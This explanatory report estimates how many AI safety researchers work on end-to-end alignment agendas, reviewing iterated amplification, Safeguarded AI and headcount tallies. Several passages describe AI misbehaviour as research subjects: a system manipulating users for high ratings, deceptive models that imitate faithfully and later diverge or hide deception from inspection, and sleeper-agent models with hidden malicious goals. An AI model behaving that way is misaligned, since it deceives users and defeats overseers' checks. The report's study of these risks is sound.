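# How many AI safety researchers work on complete solutions to alignment, and how much money backs them

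## What counts as a complete route to safe AI, and what is being counted

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on some signal, such as examples to copy or ratings from people. That signal may capture only part of what people want. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of a system that maximises user-reported satisfaction and ends up manipulating users into giving high ratings. Even with a perfect signal, a system might score well while pursuing some other goal, and the difference might show only after release. Both problems get worse as AI systems take on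 work that people cannot check.

Alignment research is part of technical AI safety, the research and engineering that aims to stop AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Technical AI safety excludes policy, advocacy and field-building (recruiting and training new researchers). A few research plans in the field are end-to-end agendas, which are intended to produce a safe and highly capable AI system if every step succeeds. Most researchers instead do subproblem work, which addresses one part of the safety problem and may be useful to several overall plans or not tied to any one of them.

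Several groups have tried to count the people and money behind each kind of work. Their totals depend a good deal on where they draw the line between the two kinds and on what they count as one researcher.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification while at OpenAI. According to a 2020 explainer, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, many people considered it the most complete agenda in AI safety.

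Christiano and colleagues propose a way to train AI on tasks that no person can reliably demonstrate or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A model trained to imitate human judgment on such a task would inherit human mistakes, and training on real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each data point. They propose to build the training signal from answers to easier questions instead.

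1. A person receives the hard question and breaks it into smaller ones: how useful each design would be, what it would cost, what might go wrong.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into one.
3. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly, from the original question alone.
4. The person now has better helpers and takes on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

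Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls the person's work with the copies "amplification" and the training step "distillation". With H for the person and X for the model, each cycle computes

new X = Distill(Amplify(H, X)).

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and X learns only to copy what H can do alone. Suppose H then consults two copies of X each time, and training reproduces the result perfectly. X stands in for one person after the first cycle, three after the second (H plus two stand-ins), seven after the third, and 2ⁿ − 1 after n cycles, or 1,023 after ten. Real training would fall short of this, but this growth is why people hope the model will come to act like an enormous organisation in which every member is H. H's values would enter through the way H splits questions and weighs the answers, so nobody would have to write them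 down as a formula.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. It learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. A hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up messy real-world questions.

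A training signal is also only part of a route to safe AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists four things that anyone proposing to build safe advanced AI with current machine learning has to explain, and iterated amplification has difficulties with all four.

Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like a model that pursued what training rewards. Here training rewards imitation of H and the helpers, so outer alignment depends on whether a vast tree of people consulting one another would answer well, or whether a mistake could spread through it. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. The basic training loop doesn't ensure this, because a deceptive model could imitate faithfully for the time being and then serve as H's helper in every later cycle. The version that Hubinger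 analyses therefore adds a step in which H and the current copies inspect each new model, using tools that look inside it and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Hubinger doubts that this would catch every deceptive model, because hiding a deception may be easier than finding one.

The remaining two concern competition. A leading developer has to be able to train the system without losing its lead (training competitiveness), and the finished system has to do the jobs that people want from advanced AI (performance competitiveness). The system will fall short on performance if some problems require insights that can't be reached by breaking the problem into smaller questions.

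In her summary, Cotra describes amplification and distillation as "slots" in a template and acknowledges that filling them required capabilities nobody yet had. The label "end-to-end" therefore describes what a plan is meant to do, not whether it is finished or would work.

### A probe, for contrast

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and the linear probe is one of its simpler techniques. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers record the activations h in cases where the model lies and cases where it is honest. They then look for weights w and an offset b such that the score w · h + b is positive for the lies and negative for the honest statements. Developers can then compute the score while the model runs and investigate any output that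 makes the score positive. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry in an online catalogue of research agendas, describes helping to detect hidden goals as a hoped-for near-term use of probes and similar tools.

A reliable deception probe would greatly help iterated amplification, which needs some way to inspect each new model, and it would help most other plans too. But it gives developers no objective to train on and no way to fix a model it flags, and a probe trained on known lies may miss a new kind.

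It can be hard to tell whether someone is working on a complete solution. A researcher who builds probes for the inspection step of an end-to-end agenda may do the same daily work as one who builds them to debug a chatbot. Whoever does the counting has to choose whether to classify researchers by the purpose of their work or by the activity itself.

### Three tests: ambition, coverage and scaling

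There are at least three ways to decide whether an agenda is end-to-end, and they do not pick out the same agendas.

The simplest test is to take researchers at their word about what they are trying to solve, which makes it a test of ambition. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan to learn from human feedback what to reward, passes because it sets out how solving a collection of smaller problems can yield agents that follow their users' intentions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also passes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes a hoped-for pipeline for aligning a powerful AI. ARC would watch the network's structure form during training, use that knowledge to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The pipeline also needs "something to align to",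 a mathematical function that scores how good the model's behaviour is. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on it lately.

Stating an ambition to solve the whole problem is easy, then, and it also matters how much that whole includes. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* presents even iterated amplification as an answer to one specific aspect of a wider problem, namely how to keep a race between AI developers from ending in catastrophe.

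One test of coverage counts the core problems that an agenda addresses. The usual list is the 13 problems in David "davidad" Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). They include the difficulty of specifying human values, the tendency of goals to generalise wrongly in new situations, and the ability of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to fool its human supervisors. Reviews of research agendas have adopted the list as the "orthodox alignment problems", although Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* describes it as "noncanonical", the view of one part of the field.

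Coverage also has flaws as a test of completeness, though it looks more objective than ambition. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists which of the problems each agenda could help with, and its entry for evaluations, meaning tests of what a trained model can do, is "none". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists three for unlearning, the selective removal of knowledge from a trained model. Hardly anyone would call unlearning a complete route to safe AI, so the test needs a threshold, and it is not clear how to set one in a principled way. One of the 13 problems is that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. No technical work on one's own system prevents that, so a purely technical agenda cannot cover all 13.

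The last test is whether a method's developers intend it to keep working however capable the AI becomes. Iterated amplification is meant to do this, since the supervision is supposed to grow along with the model. Its success depends on a strong assumption, which Cotra's summary spells out. The assumption is that at least some human experts are above a threshold of general ability beyond which a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

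Dalrymple's own proposal, Safeguarded AI, does very well on coverage and arguably fails on scaling. People, with help from AI, write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a formal specification of what would count as a catastrophe. A powerful AI inside a sealed computing environment then searches for a plan to carry out a limited task, such as supplying clean water. The AI must prove that its plan keeps the probability of catastrophe below a bound, and a trusted program checks the proof. A timer shuts the system down after a fixed period so that people can change course.

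Dalrymple proposes answers to all 13 problems, including worldwide limits on computing power to deal with reckless competitors. These answers are theoretical. Dalrymple told a sceptical reader that the framework for modelling the world was the hard part, and did not expect existing proof methods to scale well.

Dalrymple expects the proof check to hold against a superintelligent search, which counts in the plan's favour on scaling. But people could use that search only for bounded tasks over limited periods. In Dalrymple's words, this would "buy humanity some time" to work on the harder problem of fully aligning AI with human values. Someone who counts only indefinitely scalable methods could reasonably leave Safeguarded AI out, even though going by the list of 13 would put it at the top.

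### Ten people, counted three ways

Even people who agree on which agendas are end-to-end can arrive at different shares, because they count researchers differently. A headcount is the number of individuals. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two people at half time make one FTE. An author count is the number of different names on a set of papers. Here are ten imaginary researchers over one year:

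| Who | Headcount | FTE | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, full time; two publish | 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Two researchers, half time; both publish | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| One engineer, full time, who signs no papers | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One student, full time from July, with nothing out yet | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three professors at a tenth of their time; all publish | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5.8 | 7 |

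The counting method affects shares even more than totals. Suppose the three professors work on an end-to-end agenda and the other seven people work on subproblems. The end-to-end share could then correctly be reported as 30% by headcount (3 of 10), 43% by authors (3 of 7) or about 5% by FTE (0.3 of 5.8).

Of the three, FTE probably comes closest to measuring how much effort goes into something, which is what people want to know. It is also the hardest to observe, because records of how people divide their time are mostly private, while staff pages and author lists are often public. Published FTE figures therefore tend to be rough guesses. For unlearning, Arb Research gives a range of 10 to 50 FTE.

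### Why anyone wants the share

Funders want to know where their next grant would add most, and people choosing a career want to know the same about their time. Arb Research says one purpose of its review is to help new researchers orient themselves. Impressions of the field can be badly wrong. For example, the post *PSA* grew out of a conversation with someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community works directly on aligning superintelligent AI.

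Much of this rests on the idea of neglect. If each extra researcher on a topic adds less than the one before, a newcomer does more good where few people work. In a simple model where the value of research on a topic grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, the sixth person adds about 90 times as much as the 501st.

That holds only if the two lines of research are equally promising, which people usually dispute. Few people may work on complete routes because nobody thought to fund them, or because many researchers looked and saw no way to start. Sometimes too few people have the right expertise. The ARC researcher who called "something to align to" the most neglected part of the agenda explained that productive work on it takes a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent grasp of the wider alignment field, and that not many people have both.

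## Headcounts made by adding up organisations

An organisation tally lists every organisation known to work on AI safety, estimates how many people at each one do that work, and adds up the estimates. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a crude estimate on Twitter of 100 researchers, based on about ten groups with about ten researchers each. Stephen McAleese collected this and several similar guesses in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), then counted organisation by organisation and got about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

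### The 2022 tally

McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. That leaves out topics such as AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese counted engineers and analysts as researchers, along with scientists.

McAleese used each organisation's staff page where possible. Otherwise, McAleese asked people who worked there, counted the names on its publications or used LinkedIn's employee figures, in descending order of trust. Counting names helped most with large companies. For DeepMind, McAleese counted the different names on papers tagged as safety research. For OpenAI, McAleese sorted the publications by hand first. The resulting estimates were 20 researchers at each of these two companies and, with low confidence, 15 at Anthropic.

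The technical table adds up to 277 and the non-technical one to 86, which McAleese rounded up to 300 and 100. The biggest technical entry is a row called "Other", which counts 80 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and who worked at none of the listed organisations. Many were independent researchers, students or members of training programmes.

McAleese also gave a range for each row. For the technical rows, the low ends add up to 99 and the high ends to 558, but these totals assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the range would shrink to roughly 200–375. The right range is probably between these two in width, because a mistaken idea of who counts as a safety researcher would affect every row at once.

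### The 2025 tally and its categories

For the second tally, McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and recent output, then made what the 2025 post calls "an intuitive guess". For companies, McAleese used published research agendas and results to estimate how many people worked on them, counting only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. This gave 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

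The technical list comes to 629 FTEs. Three of its organisations, with 25 FTEs between them, had closed or stopped technical work in 2024, which leaves 604. McAleese gave every organisation one research category. Adding up the rows for the active organisations produces this breakdown:

| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 | 31% |
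| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 3 | 8 | 1% |
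| Seven categories with one organisation each | 7 | 20 | 3% |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 100% |

The seven small categories are forecasting (5 FTEs), theoretical research (4), monitoring models' written reasoning (4), value learning (3), the risk of locking in bad values or institutions (2), provably safe AI (1) and brain-like AI (1).

McAleese's summary lists miscellaneous research, language model safety and interpretability as the top three categories by both organisations and FTEs, but the table rows show more FTEs in evaluations than in language model safety. Half of the 100 evaluations FTEs are at one employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

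None of these categories corresponds to end-to-end work, because they are topics and techniques, and a complete plan usually draws on several. Two of the small categories come close, but only because each contains a single organisation that happens to have a complete plan. These are ARC, in theoretical research, and ARIA, the British agency that funds Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, in provably safe AI. ARIA is counted as one FTE, which can hardly include the outside researchers the programme pays.

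Other work on complete routes is hidden in the miscellaneous category. McAleese put scalable oversight there, alongside research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided, such as iterated amplification. The category also includes 10 FTEs at LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set up to develop AI that is safe by design.

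The same category includes MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Apart Research, which have 78 FTEs between them. Much of their work is training researchers, providing office space or running short research events. A count of technical AI safety staff that excludes field-building would have to leave out some of these people, but the table doesn't show how many.

The non-technical rows list 223 FTEs in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy, and 26 across forecasting, whistleblower support and a watchdog. They total 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, slightly fewer than the 500 at 49 organisations in McAleese's text. The largest employer is the European AI Office, with 50.

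### How founding dates become a growth curve

McAleese had no yearly staff records, so for both tallies McAleese estimated past staff numbers from founding dates. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation's staff had grown steadily from zero in its founding year to its current size. In 2025 McAleese assumed that each organisation had had its current staff from the beginning. The 2025 tally therefore includes 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2015, based on a founding date of 2010 and 30 safety FTEs in 2025, whereas steady growth would have given 10.

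McAleese then fitted exponential curves to the reconstructed totals, and these are the source of the published growth rates:

| | Technical organisations | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tally | 14% a year | 28% a year |
| 2025 tally | 24% a year | 21% a year |

At least part of the fall from 28% to 21% comes from the new assumption that old organisations had as many staff when they started as they have now. This raises the headcounts for the early years, which makes growth look slower.

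It also produces odd jumps. The 2025 list implies that technical FTEs rose from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016, because five groups it lists as founded in 2016, including OpenAI, are counted from that year with all 52 of the people McAleese assigned to them in 2025.

The choice of rule affects even estimates of recent growth. Under the constant-staff rule, the organisations on the 2025 list had 386 FTEs in 2022 and grew by 16% a year to reach 604. Under the straight-line rule, they had only about 130 in 2022 and grew by about 66% a year. Neither rule is realistic. The straight-line rule assigns zero staff in 2022 to organisations founded that year, although McAleese had counted ten people each at two of them, Conjecture and the Fund for Alignment Research, in 2022.

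Comparing the two published totals avoids the reconstruction, but they don't cover the same groups. Going from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. However, the 2025 list has no "Other" row for unaffiliated researchers. Without that row, the 2022 total is 197, and growth to 604 would be 45% a year. Some of this growth is only apparent, because the 2025 list also includes many organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had not listed then.

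The 2022 post predicted about 1,000 technical researchers by 2028. The same model gives 484 for 2025, when McAleese counted 604 and reported an error of about 20%. This is weak evidence for the model, since the later count covers a wider set of organisations. For the non-technical field, McAleese fitted a straight line and reported growth of roughly 30% a year, which can only be an average over the period because a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate.

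One reader compared the 21% with the growth of AI companies and of machine learning papers, and concluded that the number of people making AI more capable was probably growing faster, at 30–40% a year. The 21% depends heavily on the assumption about early staffing, so the gap could easily be smaller or nonexistent.

### What readers corrected

Much of the tallies' usefulness comes from corrections prompted by readers. In 2022 a reader objected that the Alignment Forum row counted some people twice, because several of the top authors worked at organisations already in the table. McAleese checked six months of authors by hand, removed the duplicates, and replaced the row with the remaining 80 people.

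Another reader argued that the non-technical total, then 93, should be about 55, because several policy institutes had only a few staff working on AI safety and two listed organisations had no full-time researchers. McAleese removed those two organisations and lowered several other entries, but kept 10 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that the reader said had well under 10. The total fell only to 86, partly because McAleese had meanwhile added people elsewhere.

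The second tally drew similar objections. The table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, which McAleese called a mistake. The corrected table lists it once, with 30, but still gives a total of 645, although the rows add up to 629. A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's 30. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, not 10. The same person pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing.

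The non-technical count, by contrast, seems too high. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks from highly capable AI.

The complaints about earlier years concerned the constant-staff rule. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, but the 2025 curve shows around 50 for 2015. McAleese agreed that the estimate of 50 was too high and explained the assumption behind it.

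A different reader noticed that the second tally had raised the historical figures throughout, with the 2016 estimate going from under 50 to over 100. The reader argued that if each new count finds people who had already been working in the field for years, the current count probably misses people too, and the true number could be 50–100% higher than McAleese's. McAleese replied that the figures had risen because the new list had more organisations and because the staffing rule had changed. Only the first reason supports the reader's argument, so the revisions suggest an undercount but are not enough to infer one of 50–100%.

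Readers also asked why the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese acknowledged that counting only full-time safety teams could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. The count could also miss academics who do relevant research without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese accepted that the tally measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, as a proxy for the size of the field.

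### 80,000 Hours' estimates

80,000 Hours has published several headcounts. The one with a full account of its method, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (January 2023), estimates that 400 full-time equivalents were working directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters were in technical research. The previous figure was 300, and the post attributes the increase to better estimation rather than growth in the field.

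The 400 combines three counts:

| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, which includes a share of academic computer science | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 tally, slightly recategorised | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

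80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is the cube root of their product. A single high estimate raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. For technical staff, the result is ∛(196 × 580 × 267), or about 312. The same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107.

The match between 80,000 Hours' 400 and McAleese's 400 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80,000 Hours used McAleese's tally as one of its three inputs. The spread is more informative, with three reasonable ways of counting technical researchers in the same year differing by a factor of three. The highest count included an allowance for academics.

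80,000 Hours left out people still training for the field and people whose work reduces existential risk only indirectly. It guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting roles. One reader disliked the emphasis on "direct" work, because many other researchers do work that is technically indistinguishable from it.

Later figures from the same charity are higher and much vaguer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, from 2025, says McAleese's total of 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. The article suggests that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on power-seeking AI. Qureshi (2026) repeats this figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which 80,000 Hours published in February. Neither article shows a calculation. The number is plausible given what readers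 told McAleese, but it covers governance, misuse and other AI risks as well as alignment, so it can't be used as a total for technical AI safety.

### A 2026 count of four companies

McAleese's estimates are weakest for the companies. Parmy Olson wrote a column about them in March 2026, which Bloomberg published as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to the version in Mint, titled *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Olson asked the companies for numbers, but they declined to provide any. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

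Glass.ai found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. It found 119 at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure from six months earlier.

Hiring may explain some of this difference, but the definitions also differ a lot. Glass.ai included people who work on security, people who work on protecting users' mental health, temporary fellows, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, whereas McAleese counted full-time research teams.

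OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low, and again gave none of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, in which case even a company with complete staff records would have to decide how much of each person's time to count.

McAleese's entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85 FTEs, or 14% of the active technical total. Replacing them with Glass.ai's count of 373 people would raise the total to 892 and the three companies' share to 42%. This change shows how much estimates of who does safety research depend on a few employers that publish no staff figures. However, 892 is not a better estimate of the field, because the two counts measure different things.

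### One label per organisation

Even perfect headcounts would not show what share of researchers work on end-to-end solutions, because a tally like McAleese's puts all of an organisation's staff in one category. McAleese labelled Anthropic "interpretability" and counted all 40 of its FTEs there. But 80,000 Hours describes other kinds of research at Anthropic, including constitutional AI, which trains a model to revise its answers according to written principles. It also describes the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers gave models hidden malicious goals and then tested whether safety training removed them.

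Suppose McAleese had labelled Anthropic "safety of large language models" instead, which would have been just as defensible. Nobody changes jobs and the total stays at 604:

| | Anthropic under interpretability | Anthropic under language models |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 (20%) | 82 (14%) |
| Safety of large language models | 82 (14%) | 122 (20%) |

Each category now has the total the other had before, so anyone using the table to decide which of the two is more neglected would reach the opposite conclusion.

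For the end-to-end share the difficulty is worse, because the quantity is probably small. Write N for the number of safety staff at an organisation and p for the fraction of them who work on an end-to-end agenda. The share for the whole field is

share = Σ(p × N) / ΣN,

where the sums run over all organisations. A tally provides an estimate of each N. One label per organisation forces every p to be 0 or 1.

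Giving each organisation a single label does little harm for a group like ARC, which has four people and a common plan. But if 4 of Anthropic's 40 FTEs worked on a complete route to safe AI, they should add 0.7 percentage points to the share of the field doing such work. A single label would add either 0 or 6.6 points, so the share would be wrong either way.

Leaving the large companies unlabelled doesn't help much. If the fraction p were known for every organisation except Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the end-to-end share could lie anywhere in a range 14 percentage points wide, or 42 points wide using Glass.ai's headcounts for those three companies.

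A tally could give each organisation several rows. McAleese already splits the UK AI Security Institute this way, with 50 FTEs for evaluations in the technical table and 25 for governance in the non-technical table. Splitting a company's technical staff by research agenda would also require knowing who works on what inside the company. Some reviews instead list the agendas first and then estimate the staff behind each one.

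## Reviews that estimate the staff behind each research agenda

A review sorted by research agenda rather than by organisation can list a company under several agendas and give an end-to-end agenda with three researchers its own entry. But the reviewers have to decide where one agenda stops and the next begins, which is about as hard as deciding who counts as a safety researcher.

The main series is three "shallow reviews" that Gavin Leech and colleagues at Arb Research published in November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. A 2022 survey was organized mostly by employer rather than by research agenda.

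### The 2022 survey

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) describes the work of 24 organisations, academic labs and small projects. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours on it. They expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them, and several of the people whose work they described did so.

Their main table lists each group's problem focus, approach and scale. The scale column can't give a total, because it mixes FTEs, research staff, PhD students and one person's summer project, and two academic labs have no number at all. But three of its entries can be compared with McAleese's tally from the same year:

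| | Larsen and Lifland | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 20–25 on two alignment teams | 20 |
| OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers | 20 |
| Anthropic | about 35 technical staff, marked as uncertain | 15 |

The gap for Anthropic probably comes from counting all technical staff instead of only safety researchers.

Most rows in the survey's table are organisations, so the survey shares some of the problems of a tally. One row gives 11 research staff for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, but the text describes several unrelated lines of research there. One is Vanessa Kosoy's, which aims at a complete solution to alignment, and the table doesn't show how many of the 11 worked on it.

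John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is listed separately, with about two FTEs. As Larsen and Lifland describe it, Wentworth's plan was to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. The step after that is given only as an ellipsis. This is a complete route by the test of ambition, although all the work at the time was on the first step. OpenAI's safety team also had a complete route, planning to build a first aligned system that could help people solve the rest of the problem.

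Larsen and Lifland knew little about academic alignment research and included only a few academics. They also left out many independent researchers.

### How the first shallow review chose its agendas

In 2023, Leech and colleagues tried to index every active agenda they could find. An agenda qualified if they had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. These criteria allowed them to include one-person agendas, which a list of organisations tends to miss, but also made the list depend on whom they knew. They left out governance and secret work, and didn't look for relevant research by companies and academics who don't call it alignment. They guessed that the review contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

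Each entry has a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", which explains how the work could lead to safer AI. Most also list some names, critics, funders and an estimate of full-time-equivalent staff. The estimates are single numbers, some with question marks to show doubt, such as "2", "11?" and "1??". Many entries have only a question mark instead of a number, and the entry for ARC's theory team has no estimate.

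The review sorts the agendas under four main headings: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. A fifth heading covers organisations that make many different bets. The theory heading includes a category called "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". "Galaxy-brained" is internet slang for reasoning that is either brilliant or absurdly overcomplicated.

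### The five end-to-end entries

The first is Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to define an aligned agent mathematically before anyone tries to train one. Larsen and Lifland compare the approach to chess. The minimax algorithm plays perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. It is far too slow to run, but understanding it let people look for faster approximations. Kosoy hopes to do the same for alignment.

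One obstacle is that the standard theory of rational agents assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world. An AI is part of the world, so a complete description would have to include the AI and everything in its memory, which can't fit inside that same memory. Kosoy's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent work with a set C of probability distributions that describes only what it knows. The agent picks the action a with the best worst case:

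maximise over a: min over p in C of E_p[U(a)],

where U is how much the agent values the outcome. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. A bet on heads then wins at least 40% of the time and a bet on tails at least 30%, so the agent bets on heads without having to settle on a single probability.

Kosoy used an extension of this theory in a 2022 alignment proposal called PreDCA. According to Larsen and Lifland, the AI would work out its goal in four steps:

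1. It finds all the agents that existed before it did. To check whether the universe is running a given program, it considers whether the physical world would be different if the program's output were different.
2. It discards agents that are very powerful or unlike humans.
3. It infers what each of the remaining agents is trying to achieve.
4. It combines their goals and adopts the result as its own.

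It was unclear whether this would ensure that a trained model pursued the combined goal. The theory also has the odd consequence that the AI's goal can never count running more computations as bad, even if those computations involve suffering. Larsen gave theory of this kind a less than 10% chance of connecting with modern machine learning in time, but considered it by far the most promising direction known if alignment turns out to require a formal understanding of AI systems.

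The second entry is the Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple later developed into Safeguarded AI. In this plan, AI systems build a detailed simulation of the world that people can understand, and people express preferences about the futures it could contain. An AI then plans within the simulation, and a formal check confirms that it respects those preferences, at least in broad terms. Leech and colleagues point out that this avoids the hard problem of extracting knowledge hidden in an opaque network, because people can read the simulation directly. It doesn't avoid the problem of ontology, which is how to match the AI's picture of the world to the human one. A proof that nobody will be harmed is useless if "nobody" and "harmed" refer to the wrong things in the simulation.

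Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark's provably safe systems are closely related to Safeguarded AI. Engineers would write formal models of physical and social systems and define "guardrails" that rule out certain actions. In both agendas, the AI would have to prove that each action it recommends is allowed. A simple program can check such a proof, even if finding it took enormous effort. The reviewers hoped the two efforts would merge.

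Cognitive emulation came from Conjecture, an alignment company. Its researchers wanted to restrict AI systems to partial imitations of human reasoning because they expected that an AI using the same rules of thumb as people wouldn't go to extremes. The result would be a limited tool that helps people cope with more dangerous AI, and Conjecture doesn't intend the method to scale indefinitely. The plan also relies on politics, since governments might find it easier to ban unlimited systems if the limited tools were useful enough.

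The last entry is question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), by Tamsin Leake. Leake wants to give the AI a goal that consists entirely of formal mathematics, because an AI's concepts may change as it learns, which could change any goal that depends on them. The "interval" is a stretch of time in which a person receives a question and writes an answer. The formal goal depends on what that person would have written in reply to a different question. The AI could derive its objective by working out the answers to many such questions, including questions about what to value. This resembles iterated amplification. Leake first wants a goal that would lead to good actions if an AI with unlimited computing power pursued it. The next task would be to design a real AI that acts well enough on the same goal.

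### Why these five

Whether the 2023 review classed an agenda as an end-to-end solution depended on a judgment about its ambition. A reader asked where the Open Agency Architecture belonged, and the author who replied had put it with the end-to-end solutions "for its ambition", though "there are various places it could go". The reader also described a hypothetical project to design an agent from a probabilistic world model and a planner that aims for "good enough" outcomes. The author thought it could go under end-to-end solutions, getting AI to learn what people want, or methods for breaking tasks down, depending on how ambitious it was.

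The review puts other ambitious plans in different categories. OpenAI's Superalignment project, which planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have it help with the rest of the problem, is in "make AI solve it". The control category includes mild optimisation, which means designing AI to settle for good outcomes instead of pursuing the best possible one, although its entry calls it a "moonshot" at a recipe for fully aligned AI. The same category includes Steven Byrnes's project to find out how the brain produces social and moral instincts and to adapt some of them for AI. Iterated amplification has no entry of its own.

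The five entries are therefore a narrower group than all agendas that aim to solve the whole problem. Four rely on formal mathematics or proof, which suggests that entries were selected for being "galaxy-brained" at least as much as for being "end-to-end".

### What changed in 2024

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has no end-to-end category. The reviewers collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by popularity and novelty. They also searched conference proceedings and the preprint server arXiv for work not posted on the field's usual forums. They say they ultimately decided what to include by "vibes". They spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information.

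They split up or merged the five end-to-end entries, and most staff estimates became ranges. This is what happened to the five by 2025:

| 2023 entry | FTEs, 2023 | FTEs, 2024 | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Open Agency Architecture | 5? | Merged into guaranteed-safe AI: 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Provably safe systems | 1?? | Merged into guaranteed-safe AI: 10–50 | 10–100 |
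| Cognitive emulation | 11? | 1–10, as "cognitive software" | No estimate; no public output |
| QACI | 3? | 1–10 | No entry among the theory agendas |

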